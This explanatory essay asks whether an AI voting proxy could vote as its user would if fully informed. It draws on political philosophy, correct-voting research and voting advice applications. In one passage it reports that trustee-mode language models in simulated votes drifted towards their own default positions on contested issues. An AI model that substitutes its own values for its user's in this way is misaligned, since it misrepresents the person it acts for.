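# Can an AI Proxy Vote as Its User Would If Fully Informed?

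## What an AI voting proxy is asked to do, and what "fully informed" means

An AI proxy is a software agent that recommends or casts votes for one particular person. It infers that person's views from conversations, questionnaires or past votes, reads the ballot, and works out a vote on each item. A chatbot that summarises a ballot measure for whoever asks is not a proxy in this sense, because it doesn't act for a particular person.

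Researchers usually test an AI voting proxy by checking whether it gives the same answers as its user. But people sometimes vote based on mistaken beliefs, and a proxy that copies their votes will repeat their mistakes. A more ambitious goal is for the proxy to vote as the user would with full information. Whether software can do that is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what "full information" means, which philosophers have debated for decades.

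### Why people want one

Much of the appeal of an AI voting proxy is that it would save time. In November 2024, Californians had to decide ten statewide propositions and vote for legislators, judges, and school board and water district members. The official voter guide ran to 128 pages. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, written by a political scientist, reports that most voters the author knows research the top of the ticket, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave blanks by the time they reach the judges. Shareholders receive a similar amount of material every year from the companies they own.

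Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, propose handing some of this work to software in stages. At first the proxy only helps its user decide. It needs to ask clarifying questions only when the user's past votes and conversations don't make their position on a new measure clear. It can also guess the user's answer to a real or made-up question, then check the guess. The proxy learns from these checks how often it has to ask, and the user learns how far to trust it. "Far more speculatively", in their words, voters could authorise the proxy to vote for them. Ballots could then carry hundreds of items, and in the proposal's most extreme version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on legislation in a single assembly.

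The proxy infers a position from what the user has said and done before, so it aims at the user's existing opinion. Yet Schneier and Sanders also expect that a user who trusts the proxy for background information might skip independent research. The plan is therefore ambiguous about measures the user has never read about, where someone has to decide how to combine the user's opinions with the proxy's information into a vote.

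Few citizens use AI for anything close to proxy voting yet. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for, which is closer to what a proxy does. Both figures include people who only planned to use it. A Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, covered in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), found that 8 percent already used chatbots for election information.

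Corporate voting has moved faster. Asset managers vote the shares they hold for clients, and for decades they have bought recommendations from two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which together control more than 90 percent of that market. At the start of 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm told clients it would drop such firms for its US votes and rely on an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ. The tool gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to the client memo quoted in the trade publication Banking Dive. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the tool gives portfolio managers recommendations. In *Letter to Shareholders* (2026), Erdoes, the division's chief executive, dates full use for US votes to April 1, 2026, and calls the system "Proxy Voting powered by SpectrumIQ".

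Proxy IQ is not a personal proxy, because J.P. Morgan Asset Management decides what is in its clients' best interest. The firm's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) commit it to voting in that interest, but its own committees write the guidelines, with the aim of raising shareholder value, and its staff may depart from them when they think a particular case calls for it. The document lists, as a potential conflict of interest, clients who want votes that would further their own interests but do not fit the firm's policies. Vanguard runs a programme on the opposite principle. Investors choose a voting policy from a menu, which is a coarse instruction but their own, and the company votes their proportionate share of the fund accordingly. Vanguard (2026) reports more than half a million participants.

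### Maria's three votes

Suppose Maria rents a flat in a city that is about to vote on a cap on yearly rent increases. She believes the cap would hold down her own rent, help other tenants about as much, cost small landlords some money, and make no difference to people still looking for a flat. She also has values about whom the measure should help. She counts tenants, flat-hunters and herself equally, and landlords half as much.

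Suppose three of her beliefs are wrong. The measure exempts newer buildings, including hers. Owners would take some flats off the rental market, which would hurt people looking for one. The cap would also help tenants in older buildings more than she thinks, because many of them would otherwise have to move out within a few years. The table gives these effects made-up numbers, with gains positive and losses negative. Maria votes yes if the weighted total is above zero.

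| Group | Weight Maria gives it | Effect she expects | Effect on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria herself | 1 | +3 | 0 |
| Other current tenants | 1 | +3 | +6 |
| People looking for a flat | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Small landlords | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Weighted total | | +5 | +1 |

Real voters don't keep such a table in their heads or decide by simple addition, but the table separates the two components of a vote and makes three different votes easy to define.

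Maria's *stated vote* is the vote she says she would cast now, with the information she has, which here is yes. Her *predicted vote* is a model's estimate of her stated vote, based on whatever information it has about her. Her *informed vote* is the vote she would cast if she had the relevant information, given some rule for what else about her stays the same. On the numbers above, it is also yes, but by a thinner margin and for different reasons, since she no longer gains anything herself.

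The gap between the stated and the informed vote is the *information effect*. A proxy's distance from the informed vote therefore has two parts. Write each vote as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with *s* for stated, *p* for predicted and *i* for informed. Then

*i* − *p* = (*i* − *s*) + (*s* − *p*),

where the first bracket is the information effect and the second is ordinary prediction error. The two can cancel. If Maria's stated vote were yes and her informed vote no, a proxy that misread her and predicted no would land on the informed vote by luck. So a claim about a proxy's *fidelity*, meaning how closely its votes match a target, is empty until somebody names the target. The same care applies to whole electorates. If a tenth of voters would switch from yes to no once they were informed and another tenth from no to yes, the overall result would not move at all, and a fifth of the individual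 votes would still be different.

### Delegates, trustees and a third possibility

The designer of an AI proxy faces an old choice in political theory, which is whether a representative should follow voters' opinions or his own judgment. In a 1774 speech, Edmund Burke told his electors in Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and that he "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

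Burke was describing a trustee, who acts on his own view of what is best for the people he represents, whereas a delegate does what those people would do. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to language models. They point out that most research implicitly treats a model as a delegate, because it scores the model against people's expressed preferences. A proxy in *delegate mode* tries to reproduce Maria's stated vote, while one in *trustee mode* uses its own judgment about what serves her.

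The trustee's vote differs from the informed vote, though both depart from what the user says for the sake of something better. In the trustee version that Fulay and colleagues tested, a model estimates how much a given voter would gain or lose from a yes and from a no, in the short and long term, and votes for the option with the larger total. For Maria, that calculation covers only the first row of the table. Given the facts, she gains nothing, so this kind of trustee has no reason to vote either way. Fully informed, Maria would still vote yes because she cares about tenants in older buildings. People often vote for things that don't benefit them, and a proxy that considers only their interests will miss their reasons for doing so.

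A broader trustee could take other people into account, but then somebody has to supply the weights in the second column, and a model without Maria's weights will use its own. In Fulay and colleagues' simulated votes, trustee mode drifted towards the model's default positions on contested issues. A proxy that aims to vote as an informed Maria would have to correct her beliefs without changing her values. It would act as a trustee on facts and a delegate on values, so it would need a way to tell facts from values.

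### What "if fully informed" leaves open

The idea looks simple in a simple example. *How to vote well* (2019), a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes a voter who cares about the environment and must choose between two policies, one good for it and one terrible. The voter mixes them up and picks the terrible one, but surely does not really prefer it. The post generalises from this case to the claim that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have with all the relevant information, so people should vote as they would if fully informed.

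The voter in this example has one value and one mistake, and any sensible way of correcting the mistake leads to the same vote. Maria has several values and several mistakes, so how she would vote if fully informed is undefined until someone specifies which facts she learns, what about her stays constant as she learns them, the order and form in which she learns them, and whether the informed Maria is voting for herself or advising the actual Maria.

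The natural way to define "fully informed" is to include only the facts that could change Maria's vote, since nearly all facts have nothing to do with rent. But selecting those facts requires already knowing how she would react to each one. The Cardiff post describes a shortcut in which survey researchers give people a political knowledge quiz and treat a perfect score as being informed, because someone who can name several foreign leaders probably knows a great deal else. This may be reasonable for a choice between parties, but it works much less well for Maria, who could answer every question correctly and still not know that the measure exempts her building.

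Some of what Maria needs to know can only be forecast. On the day of the vote, for example, nobody knows how many flats owners would withdraw. If she knew the future, she would sometimes vote differently than if she knew only the best available evidence and how uncertain it was. A proxy could only be expected to match the second vote.

Definitions of "fully informed" differ in what they hold constant about a person. The statistical models in the Cardiff post raise only the quiz score and hold constant everything else they record. At the other extreme is "extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed in 2004 and which Fulay and colleagues mention as related to the trustee. It aims for the values people would have if they knew more, reasoned better and had more time to think, so the values themselves may change.

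The difference can decide the vote. Suppose that reading about the housing market leads Maria to feel that people shut out of it deserve more concern than people already housed, so she doubles the weight on flat-hunters. With the facts unchanged, the total in the last column falls from +1 to −3 and she votes no. Her informed vote is therefore yes if her values stay fixed, but no if they may change in response to what she learns.

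Party loyalty raises the same problem. Suppose Maria usually follows a party that backs the cap. Its endorsement is a useful hint to someone who knows little about rents, but almost worthless to someone who knows a lot. Should the informed Maria keep her loyalty, or was it only a substitute for information? Temperament raises the problem too, because mastering housing policy takes unusual patience, and people who have that patience may differ from Maria in other ways. A commenter on the Cardiff post made this point, arguing that being informed probably goes together with certain values and with educational opportunities that surveys do not capture, so a model that makes people "informed" may also replace their values with someone else's.

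In the table, the order in which Maria learns the facts doesn't affect her final total if she learns all of them, because the total is a sum. But order can change her vote if she stops early. Her stated total is +5. Learning that her building is exempt lowers it to +2, and learning about the lost flats lowers it to −2, so she would now vote no. The fact about tenants in older buildings brings it back up to +1. After the first two corrections, Maria is better informed than she was at the start, yet she votes the opposite way from how she would vote with none of the corrections or all three.

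Real people's conclusions can depend on the order in which they learn the facts, even once they have learned them all, because an early story colours how they read a later one and their attention runs out. Ten facts can arrive in more than three and a half million different orders. The form of the information matters too. Maria could learn about evictions from a percentage or from an hour with a neighbour who is packing, and neither is obviously the neutral way to convey the fact.

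**Voting or advising.** An informed Maria might have used her knowledge of the housing market to find a safer lease years ago, and so have little personal use for a rent cap. If she votes for herself, her vote reflects a life that the actual Maria does not have. Asking how she would want the actual Maria to vote, given the flat the actual Maria lives in, avoids this distortion.

### Philosophers on the fully informed self

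These gaps are familiar from an older debate about what makes something good for a person. *Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for you is, roughly, what you would want if you knew everything relevant. They appeal to philosophers who want a person's good to depend on what that person cares about, but not on their ignorance.

Richard Brandt gave one of the most detailed versions in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Brandt addressed several of the gaps above. The information is limited to what is available in the person's own time, and nobody may add pressure, prestige, praise or blame. Some desires that look foolish might survive because they were fixed too firmly in childhood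 for any fact to change them, and Brandt accepted that these would count as rational. He said less about the form the information should take. David Velleman objected in 1988 that one can represent the same fact in many ways, which can move a person differently, so "vividly" does not single out one result.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), considers what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed version would want for himself. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, were he to find himself in Lonnie's place. This approach avoids a problem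 with the simpler accounts, which is that someone who knows everything has no wish to look anything up, even though the ignorant person may need to do exactly that.

David Sobel attacked the whole family of views in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To say which of several lives would be best for someone, an adviser has to know what each is like, and much of what matters in a life can be known only by living it. But someone who knows about the other lives cannot experience some of them as they are actually lived. Sobel's example is an Amish person who is unaware of the options in the wider society, since full information would remove the unawareness that is part of that life. An adviser might instead live the lives one after another, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this adviser would then have a single settled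 point of view from which to rank the lives. He also questioned whether such an adviser would be well disposed toward the person. An adviser who has known everything may find the person's actual life as limited as we find life after severe brain damage, and could give correspondingly bleak advice.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions whether a fully informed adviser's views should have authority for the person she advises. Personality affects what people notice and what strikes them as important, so to appreciate many different lives from the inside, an adviser would need traits that one person could not combine. An adviser who managed this would have become quite unlike the person she advises, and her greater knowledge does not settle whether that person should care what she thinks. Maria, for example, can grant that a housing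 economist knows more than she does and still not want to vote as the economist would.

Schneier and Sanders raise a related worry about AI proxies, which they trace to Aristotle. On this view, people form political preferences by learning, talking and arguing with each other, so software can't simply find those preferences already formed. Maria may never have asked herself how much weight to give flat-hunters relative to people who already have a home. In that case, the figure of 1 in the table is invented, and the proxy can't hold her values on this question constant because she hasn't formed any.

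### A weaker standard

Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strong against their intended target, a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but voting requires less knowledge than such a theory does. Maria needs to know whether the measure covers her building, what it would probably do to the supply of flats, and who would have to move without it. She doesn't need to compare the life of a monk with the life of a banker. The facts she needs can be stated in ordinary sentences, and she could learn them in an evening and remain recognisably Maria. A proxy has no good way to supply some relevant experience, such as what it is like to lose one's home, but that is one item among several, whereas for Sobel missing experience was nearly the whole problem.

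So one can drop "fully" and ask how Maria would vote if she were better informed about the measure. This also partly answers Rosati's challenge about authority, because Maria already treats facts of this kind as reasons. If the measure exempted her building, she would want a friend to tell her, and she would not think that learning it had made her a different person. For at least some users, one can check the proxy's answer by telling them the facts and seeing whether they stand by the vote it attributed to their informed selves.

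The weaker standard has a drawback, which Maria's running total shows. She votes no after two of the three corrections but yes after all three, so becoming better informed does not always bring a voter closer to the vote she would cast if fully informed. Whoever chooses the facts, or when to stop adding them, may therefore be choosing the vote. The only remedy is to fix the list of facts by a rule that does not depend on the resulting vote, and to let people on both sides of the measure add to the list before anyone works out where it leads. Using the weaker standard also means giving up the Cardiff post's claim to have found a person's true preferences, and claiming only that the vote does not rest on particular mistakes the voter would want corrected.

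If a user has not yet formed a preference, the proxy can ask her, as Schneier and Sanders suggest it do when it is unsure. If Maria has no view on flat-hunters, the answer she gives after some thought is the best evidence the proxy will get. If she still has no view, it is more honest to say that she has no informed vote on this measure than to compute one for her.

Filling all four gaps gives this definition. *A user's informed vote is the vote they would advise their actual self to cast if they understood the evidence, available before the vote, about what the options would do. Their values, party attachment and temperament are as they are now, and they have seen a balanced presentation in plain language whose order did not change the result.* Values are fixed by default to keep the vote the user's own. A method that lets values change as people learn measures something slightly different,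 and anyone using it must say so. The user's loyalty to their party also stays fixed, but they may rely on it less for clues about what a measure would do. If presenting the information in a different order would change the vote, the user has no single informed vote, only a range of votes that depends on the order.

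## Correct voting: checking a vote against the voter's own priorities

Nobody can observe a fully informed vote directly, so testing a proxy against one requires a measurable stand-in. Political scientists built several long before anyone proposed AI proxies, to study how well ordinary voters manage with the little they know about politics. Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, call a vote correct if the same person would have cast it with full information about the candidates. In one test, they informed people after they had voted and asked whether they would change their minds. In another, they worked out which candidate best fitted each person's own priorities and checked whether the person had chosen that candidate.

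### Asking voters whether they would switch

For the first measure, Lau and Redlawsk simulated a fictional presidential campaign on a computer. *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) describes the set-up, which they used in four experiments with adults from central New Jersey. Participants registered with a party and then voted in its primary, which had two or four candidates. Labels scrolled down the screen, and participants had to click on one to read the item behind it. The campaign offered 45 items on each of six candidates, plus 74 endorsements and poll results. The primary lasted about twenty minutes, so nobody could read everything, and an item that scrolled past unread might never come back. Sometimes a campaign advertisement took over the screen.

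In the first two experiments, participants who had voted in the primary then received complete information about two of the candidates and said whether they would keep their vote. Those who kept it had voted correctly, and those who changed it were *switchers*. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) reports that about two-thirds kept their vote. A book chapter by Lau and Redlawsk (2012), which has the same title as the 1997 article, puts the figure at 70 percent.

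This comes close to the informed vote defined above. The participants apply their own values to the new facts, so no researcher has to guess how much each fact matters to them. The researchers could also provide "complete information" because they had invented the candidates and written every fact about them. But a person who has just chosen a candidate may defend that choice out of pride, and a full file on two candidates has about ninety items, which is a lot to absorb in one sitting. In a four-way primary, a participant's best candidate might also have been one of the two left out of the comparison.

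Reading more did not reliably help participants vote correctly. Those who read widely and looked up the same things about every candidate, as textbooks on rational choice recommend, were usually the least likely to do so. Redlawsk and Lau had suggested a possible reason beforehand, that people who take in more than they can handle may start making mistakes with all of it. A proxy could read all the items without tiring, but a user who wanted to check its reasoning would face the same limit as the participants.

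### Working out the correct candidate from a survey

Running a mock campaign takes a lot of participants' time, and it can't show how people voted in a real election. The second measure, which Lau and Redlawsk call "normative naive", needs only the answers to an ordinary election survey. It is normative because experts judge where the candidates really stand, and because any consideration a voter applies to one candidate must be applied to the others. It is naive because it takes voters' own preferences and priorities as they are.

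In the laboratory the two measures correlated at about .61 and agreed in just over 74 percent of cases. Lau and colleagues regard this as strong support for the second measure, but the support is weaker when the aim is to judge one person's vote. Suppose 300 people take part, and each measure marks 200 votes as correct and 100 as incorrect. Two unrelated measures would agree 56 percent of the time by chance. With 74 percent agreement, the measures would still disagree on 78 votes, 39 in each direction. So of the 100 people who voted incorrectly according to the formula, 39 would have read everything about both candidates and stood by their choice.

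Lau and colleagues apply the second measure to the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys with interviews before and after each presidential election. They first collect every consideration on which a respondent might judge a candidate: party identification, policy questions, personality traits, the president's job performance, and the social groups the respondent feels close to. They then score each candidate on each consideration from −1 (counts fully against) to +1 (counts fully in favour), except that the group items run only from 0 to 1.

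On policy questions, the score combines the respondent's own position with the candidate's actual position. Respondents are often wrong about the candidate's position, so Lau and colleagues supply the missing information by replacing their perceptions with the average perception among people who scored above the median on the survey's factual questions. If a respondent supports higher defence spending and wrongly believes that a candidate does too, that belief no longer raises the candidate's score. For traits and job performance, they use the average rating by the more knowledgeable half for every respondent, assuming that all voters want a president who is honest and good at the job. A social group counts in a candidate's favour if knowledgeable people who felt close to that group were significantly more likely to vote for that candidate.

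Each score is then multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the respondent cares, and the candidate with the highest total is the correct one:

total for a candidate = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is a score and each *w* a weight. One can also average the products instead of adding them. The two can differ when the survey holds more considerations about one candidate than about another, because a neutral item leaves a sum unchanged but pulls an average towards zero.

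The weight a voter gives each issue can decide which candidate is the correct vote. Suppose Maria is choosing between two candidates for mayor. Candidate A agrees with her completely on policing but disagrees mildly on rents and schools, while Candidate B agrees with her completely on rents and schools but disagrees mildly on policing.

| Consideration | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | +1 | −1 |
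| Rents | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Schools | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total with equal weights of 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total with weights of 0.3, 1 and 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If Maria gives all three issues equal weight, the correct vote is A. If she gives policing less weight than the other two, the correct vote changes to B once the weight on policing falls below 0.8.

Few of the American surveys asked people how much each issue mattered to them, so Lau and colleagues infer this from which questions people answered. A policy gets a weight of 0 if the respondent has no opinion on it. If they have one, the weight starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 with the number of major candidates they are willing to attribute a position to. Party identification and the group items always have a weight of 1.

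Suppose Maria answers everything about rents and schools. She also has an opinion on policing, but can say only where A stands on it. Policing then has a weight of 0.75, and B wins by a small margin. If she also guesses where B stands, the weight becomes 1 and A wins, even if her guess is wrong. The rule assumes that people learn where candidates stand on the issues they care about, which is reasonable for attentive voters. But under this rule, someone who cares a great deal about an issue and has never found out what the candidates would do about it looks like someone who hardly cares. These are the voters whose informed vote would differ most from their stated one.

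The laboratory result is little reassurance here, because in the mock campaign Redlawsk and Lau instead inferred importance from the items each participant chose to open. The 74 percent figure therefore supports only a measure closely related to the survey measure. A proxy in conversation with its user can get the weights more easily by asking for them.

### How often people vote correctly

Lau and colleagues estimate that 75.1 percent of voters chose the correct candidate in the nine US presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. The figure ranged from under 51 percent in 1980 to just over 85 percent in 2004. Guessing between two candidates would be correct about 50 percent of the time, so the average rate is roughly halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

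The choice of formula made little difference to these totals. Lau and colleagues tried four versions, using equal or unequal weights and sums or averages. In every year, each version's figure was within five points of the mean of the four. They also checked each version against respondents' cold-to-warm ratings of the candidates. The average correlation with these ratings was .45 for equal weights and .46 for unequal weights, with either sums or averages. For comparison, a regression that chose the weights that best predicted the ratings across the whole sample reached .62.

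The gap between .46 and .62 is hard to interpret. A measure of informed votes should differ from people's current feelings where those feelings are based on mistakes, so a perfect correlation would be a bad sign. But missing considerations and wrong weights would also lower the correlation, and the ratings can't distinguish between these causes. Even with stable totals, the four versions may pick different candidates for the same person, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

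Lau and colleagues analysed 5,865 respondents from the five elections between 1988 and 2004 to find out who votes correctly. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of a correct vote as each factor goes from its lowest to its highest value, with the others held at typical levels.

| Factor | Change in the chance of a correct vote |
|---|---|
| Policy differences between the candidates, given the voter's own views | +24 points |
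| Strength of party identification | +22 points |
| Political knowledge | +20 points |
| Intensity of the campaign in the voter's state | +12 points |
| Candidates far apart in ideology | +12 points |
| Caring who wins | +11 points |
| A strong third candidate | −12 points |

Knowledge raised the estimated chance of a correct vote from 27 to 62 percent among strong partisans, but made almost no difference among people with no party attachment. This counts against the popular idea that a party label can substitute for political knowledge. Long ballots also seemed to hurt. In states with the most ballot measures, the chance of a correct presidential vote was 11 points lower, and the most educated voters did much worse than the least educated, perhaps because they tried to make sense of every item. Lau and colleagues warn that the finding about ballot measures depends on how they set up the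 analysis. If it holds, it supports giving people help with the lower half of the ballot.

*Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (Fahmy, Lau and colleagues, 2013) covers 69 elections. Political sophistication, experience and motivation again predicted correct votes, but institutions mattered more. People voted correctly less often where more parties ran and where voting centred on individual candidates. They did so more often where the parties' positions were far apart, where it was clear who was responsible for what, and where the media gave better access to information. *ANES Correct Voting* (Lau, 2024) provides estimates for all thirteen US presidential elections from 1972 to 2020, again in four versions.

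### A test in Germany

A measure of correct voting can produce a plausible figure, such as 75 percent, without measuring what it should. Rudi and Schoen (2013), in *Verwählt?* (roughly, "Voted wrong?"), tested for this problem using the 2009 German federal election. They built five versions of the measure, which put the share of correct votes between 71 and 78 percent. They then checked whether people who would be expected to vote correctly more often, such as those with more education or more interest in politics, did so.

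Most of the expected patterns appeared in eastern Germany, but hardly any did in western Germany. In the post-election survey, better-educated western Germans were less likely to have voted correctly. Rudi and Schoen conclude that none of their versions of the measure captures correct voting in the west. The percentages of correct votes looked as reasonable in the west as in the east, so nobody could have detected the failure from those percentages alone.

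Splitting the votes by party reveals a likely cause. Under the simplest version of the formula, 82 percent of Christian Democrat voters and 79 percent of Social Democrat voters had chosen correctly, but only 44 percent of those who voted for the FDP, a small liberal party. Many FDP voters probably had reasons the formula left out, although confusion could also explain the low figure. Some preferred a coalition of Christian Democrats and FDP, and voted for the smaller partner to strengthen it. When Rudi and Schoen counted such votes as correct, the FDP figure rose to 66 percent.

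Lau and colleagues accept that a tactical vote can express a person's true preferences and is hard to distinguish from a mistake using survey data. They reply that their conclusions about the United States stay the same if they use the candidate each person liked best instead of the vote, since nobody has a tactical reason to misreport whom they like. This is a fair reply for a two-party system, but it helps less where voters are choosing among coalitions, because liking one party doesn't show which government a voter wants.

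The German result also affects how we should read an American estimate. Lau and colleagues calculate that if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, Democratic candidates would have gained about 6 percent of the national vote on average and Republicans would have lost about 8. Uninformed voters may have leaned Republican by mistake, or Republican voters, like FDP voters, may have had reasons that the survey didn't cover.

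Voters' mistaken perceptions of the parties are a further problem for the cross-national work. Rudi and Schoen examined an earlier version of it, which covered thirty democracies but had too little data to correct these mistakes. Without the correction, a voter who misunderstands a party and votes accordingly counts as correct, so the measure checks only whether people vote consistently with their own beliefs, true or false. For the 1996 US election, this simpler measure gave a share of correct votes nearly twenty points higher than the usual American measure did.

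### Mistakes that the method leaves in place

Even with the correction, the American measure fixes false beliefs about where candidates stand but not false beliefs behind the voter's own positions. Maria favours a rent cap partly because she thinks it covers her building. In a mayoral election, the method would record that she favours a cap and credit the candidate who promises one, without checking her reasons.

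On a ballot measure, this method would count nearly every vote as correct, because it would compare Maria's vote on the cap with her position on the cap, which are the same thing. A more useful check would have to examine the effects she expects the cap to have and the people she wants to help, as in the table of her reasons for supporting it.

Redlawsk and Lau let voters decide for themselves what matters. They argue that theories of rational choice do not prescribe what anyone should value, and that judging candidates by their personalities is as rational as judging them by their policies. This is a good answer to a critic who wants to impose better values on voters, but it addresses only values. An opinion on rent control is also partly a prediction about what rent control will do.

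Many people also get their positions from politicians. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz compared citizens' views at different points in time and found that voters often choose a party or candidate first and then adopt its policies. If so, a high rate of correct voting may partly reflect people agreeing with whomever they had already chosen, and it would be unclear how much of the 85 percent in 2004 came from voters finding the candidate who suited them. Lau and colleagues attribute high scores in years like 2004 to clearer differences between the candidates, but clearer differences also make it easier for voters to adopt their candidate's positions.

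When a voter copies issue positions from her party, each one counts her party loyalty again as if it were a separate reason. Suppose her loyalty to party A scores +1, and she has copied two positions from the party, each worth +0.5. Two considerations of her own count against the party's candidate, at −0.8 each. With all weights at 1, the total is +0.4 and the correct vote is for A. Without the two copied positions, the total is −0.6, and in a two-candidate race the correct vote would be for the opponent.

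It would be good to remove them, but they are hard to identify. Leeper and Slothuus (2014) write in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation* that more than fifty years of research have produced no systematic account of when and how parties influence opinion. Following a party also isn't always a mistake. Someone who shares a party's values and has no time to study pension reform may do well to trust its view.

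Lau and colleagues give party identification full weight because of what they call its "preeminent theoretical status" in the study of voting. That is a reason to include it when explaining how people vote, but not necessarily when setting a standard for how they should vote. Party loyalty can be one of a voter's values or only a substitute for information, and a single survey question about party identification can't distinguish the two.

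Including party loyalty also makes one of the results partly circular. Strong partisans usually vote for their own party, and their loyalty counts toward classifying that vote as correct. Rudi and Schoen therefore did not use party identification to test their measure. They also left out political knowledge, because the parties' "true" positions come from knowledgeable respondents. Both factors are among the three largest effects in the American results.

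Evidence about people's friends suggests the same thing. In *Revisiting Social Networks and Correct Voting*, Butters and Sokhey (2021) used surveys from the four US presidential elections between 2004 and 2016 that asked people who they discussed politics with. People whose companions disagreed with them voted correctly less often. The researchers also argue, however, that people who talk to the other side have a more realistic picture of how far apart the parties are and are more open to voting for the other party's candidate. Conflicting advice may confuse people. Another possible explanation is that when a friend uses true information to persuade a voter to abandon her party, her vote would often count as incorrect, because her loyalty and the positions she took from the party still weigh against her new choice. The survey results can't separate these two explanations, and under the second,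 the voters marked as mistaken include some of the better informed.

### Voting advice applications use the same arithmetic

Millions of people already receive advice produced in much the same way. A *voting advice application* is a website that asks users what they think of a list of policy statements, compares their answers with the parties' positions, and shows which party matches best. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, ran experiments on one during the 2024 British general election. These applications calculate a match as the correct-voting measure does, but leave out party loyalty, personality and job performance. Leaving out party loyalty avoids one of the problems above. But like the measure, the applications start from users' existing opinions, so they match a user who has a mistaken view of rent control with the party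 that shares it.

They also depend on a formula for closeness. Suppose a user and two parties answer three statements on a five-point scale. Party P differs from the user by three points on the first statement and gives the same answers on the other two. Party Q differs by one, one and two points.

| Formula | Party P | Party Q | Closer party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the differences | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | P |
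| Add the squared differences | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | Q |

Squaring penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones. This suits only those users who would not tolerate a party they strongly disagree with on a single issue.

A third kind of formula is based on direction. It numbers the answers from −3 to +3, with 0 as neutral, and multiplies the user's position by the party's. For a user at +1, mildly in favour of a policy, a neutral party scores 0 and a party strongly in favour scores 3, although the neutral party is closer to the user. This assumes voters mainly want a party on their side of the question. Lau and colleagues used a formula of this type for their policy scores, and report that replacing it with ordinary distance never mattered beyond the third decimal place.

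In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) found, by contrast, that the advice individuals receive depends strongly on how closeness is modelled. They took real users' answers to StemWijzer, a popular Dutch application, and recalculated the matches under different models. The two findings are compatible because American voters usually choose between two major candidates who are far apart, and their party loyalty and views of the president count toward the total along with their policy positions, so a small change in the policy scores seldom changes the winner. Dutch voters have many parties to choose from, several of them close together, and the application uses only their policy answers.

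*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* argues that current applications fail in their own aim of making voters more competent, and it sets out four criteria for judging their recommendation methods. Users also give slightly more right-wing answers when an application's designers phrase a statement in right-wing terms, and the formula then treats those answers as the users' settled views.

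All of this also applies to an AI proxy that matches candidates to its user's opinions, except that a website's user still decides how to vote. The proxy's designers could at least run several formulas on the same answers. The choice of formula doesn't matter if they all yield the same candidate. If they don't, as with P and Q, the proxy can ask the user whether she cares more about avoiding one serious disagreement or several slight ones.

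## Simulating a fully informed electorate from surveys

Political scientists also have a method that, unlike the correct-voting method, lets people's opinions change. They estimate how a voter would decide if she knew more by looking at people who resemble her in traits such as age, income and education but know more about politics. Statisticians call this *imputation*, which means filling in a missing value, here the informed vote, with an estimate. The researchers don't have to teach anyone anything, so they can use an old survey if it measured how much each person knew.

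### How the method works

*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers survey people about how they vote or which policies they favour, record their demographic details, and test their political knowledge with questions such as who holds a certain office or which party controls Congress. They then fit a model that predicts the vote from the knowledge score and the demographic details. Next, they raise everyone's score to the maximum, keep everything else the same, and recompute the predictions. The average of the new predictions is the estimated result among fully informed voters.

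With a single demographic characteristic, the model can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*))).

*P* is the probability that a person votes yes, *K* is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* marks which of two groups they belong to. The formula turns the sum *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD* into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50 percent, a positive sum gives more, and a negative sum gives less. The effect of knowledge is *b* for the group with *D* = 0 and *b* + *d* for the group with *D* = 1.

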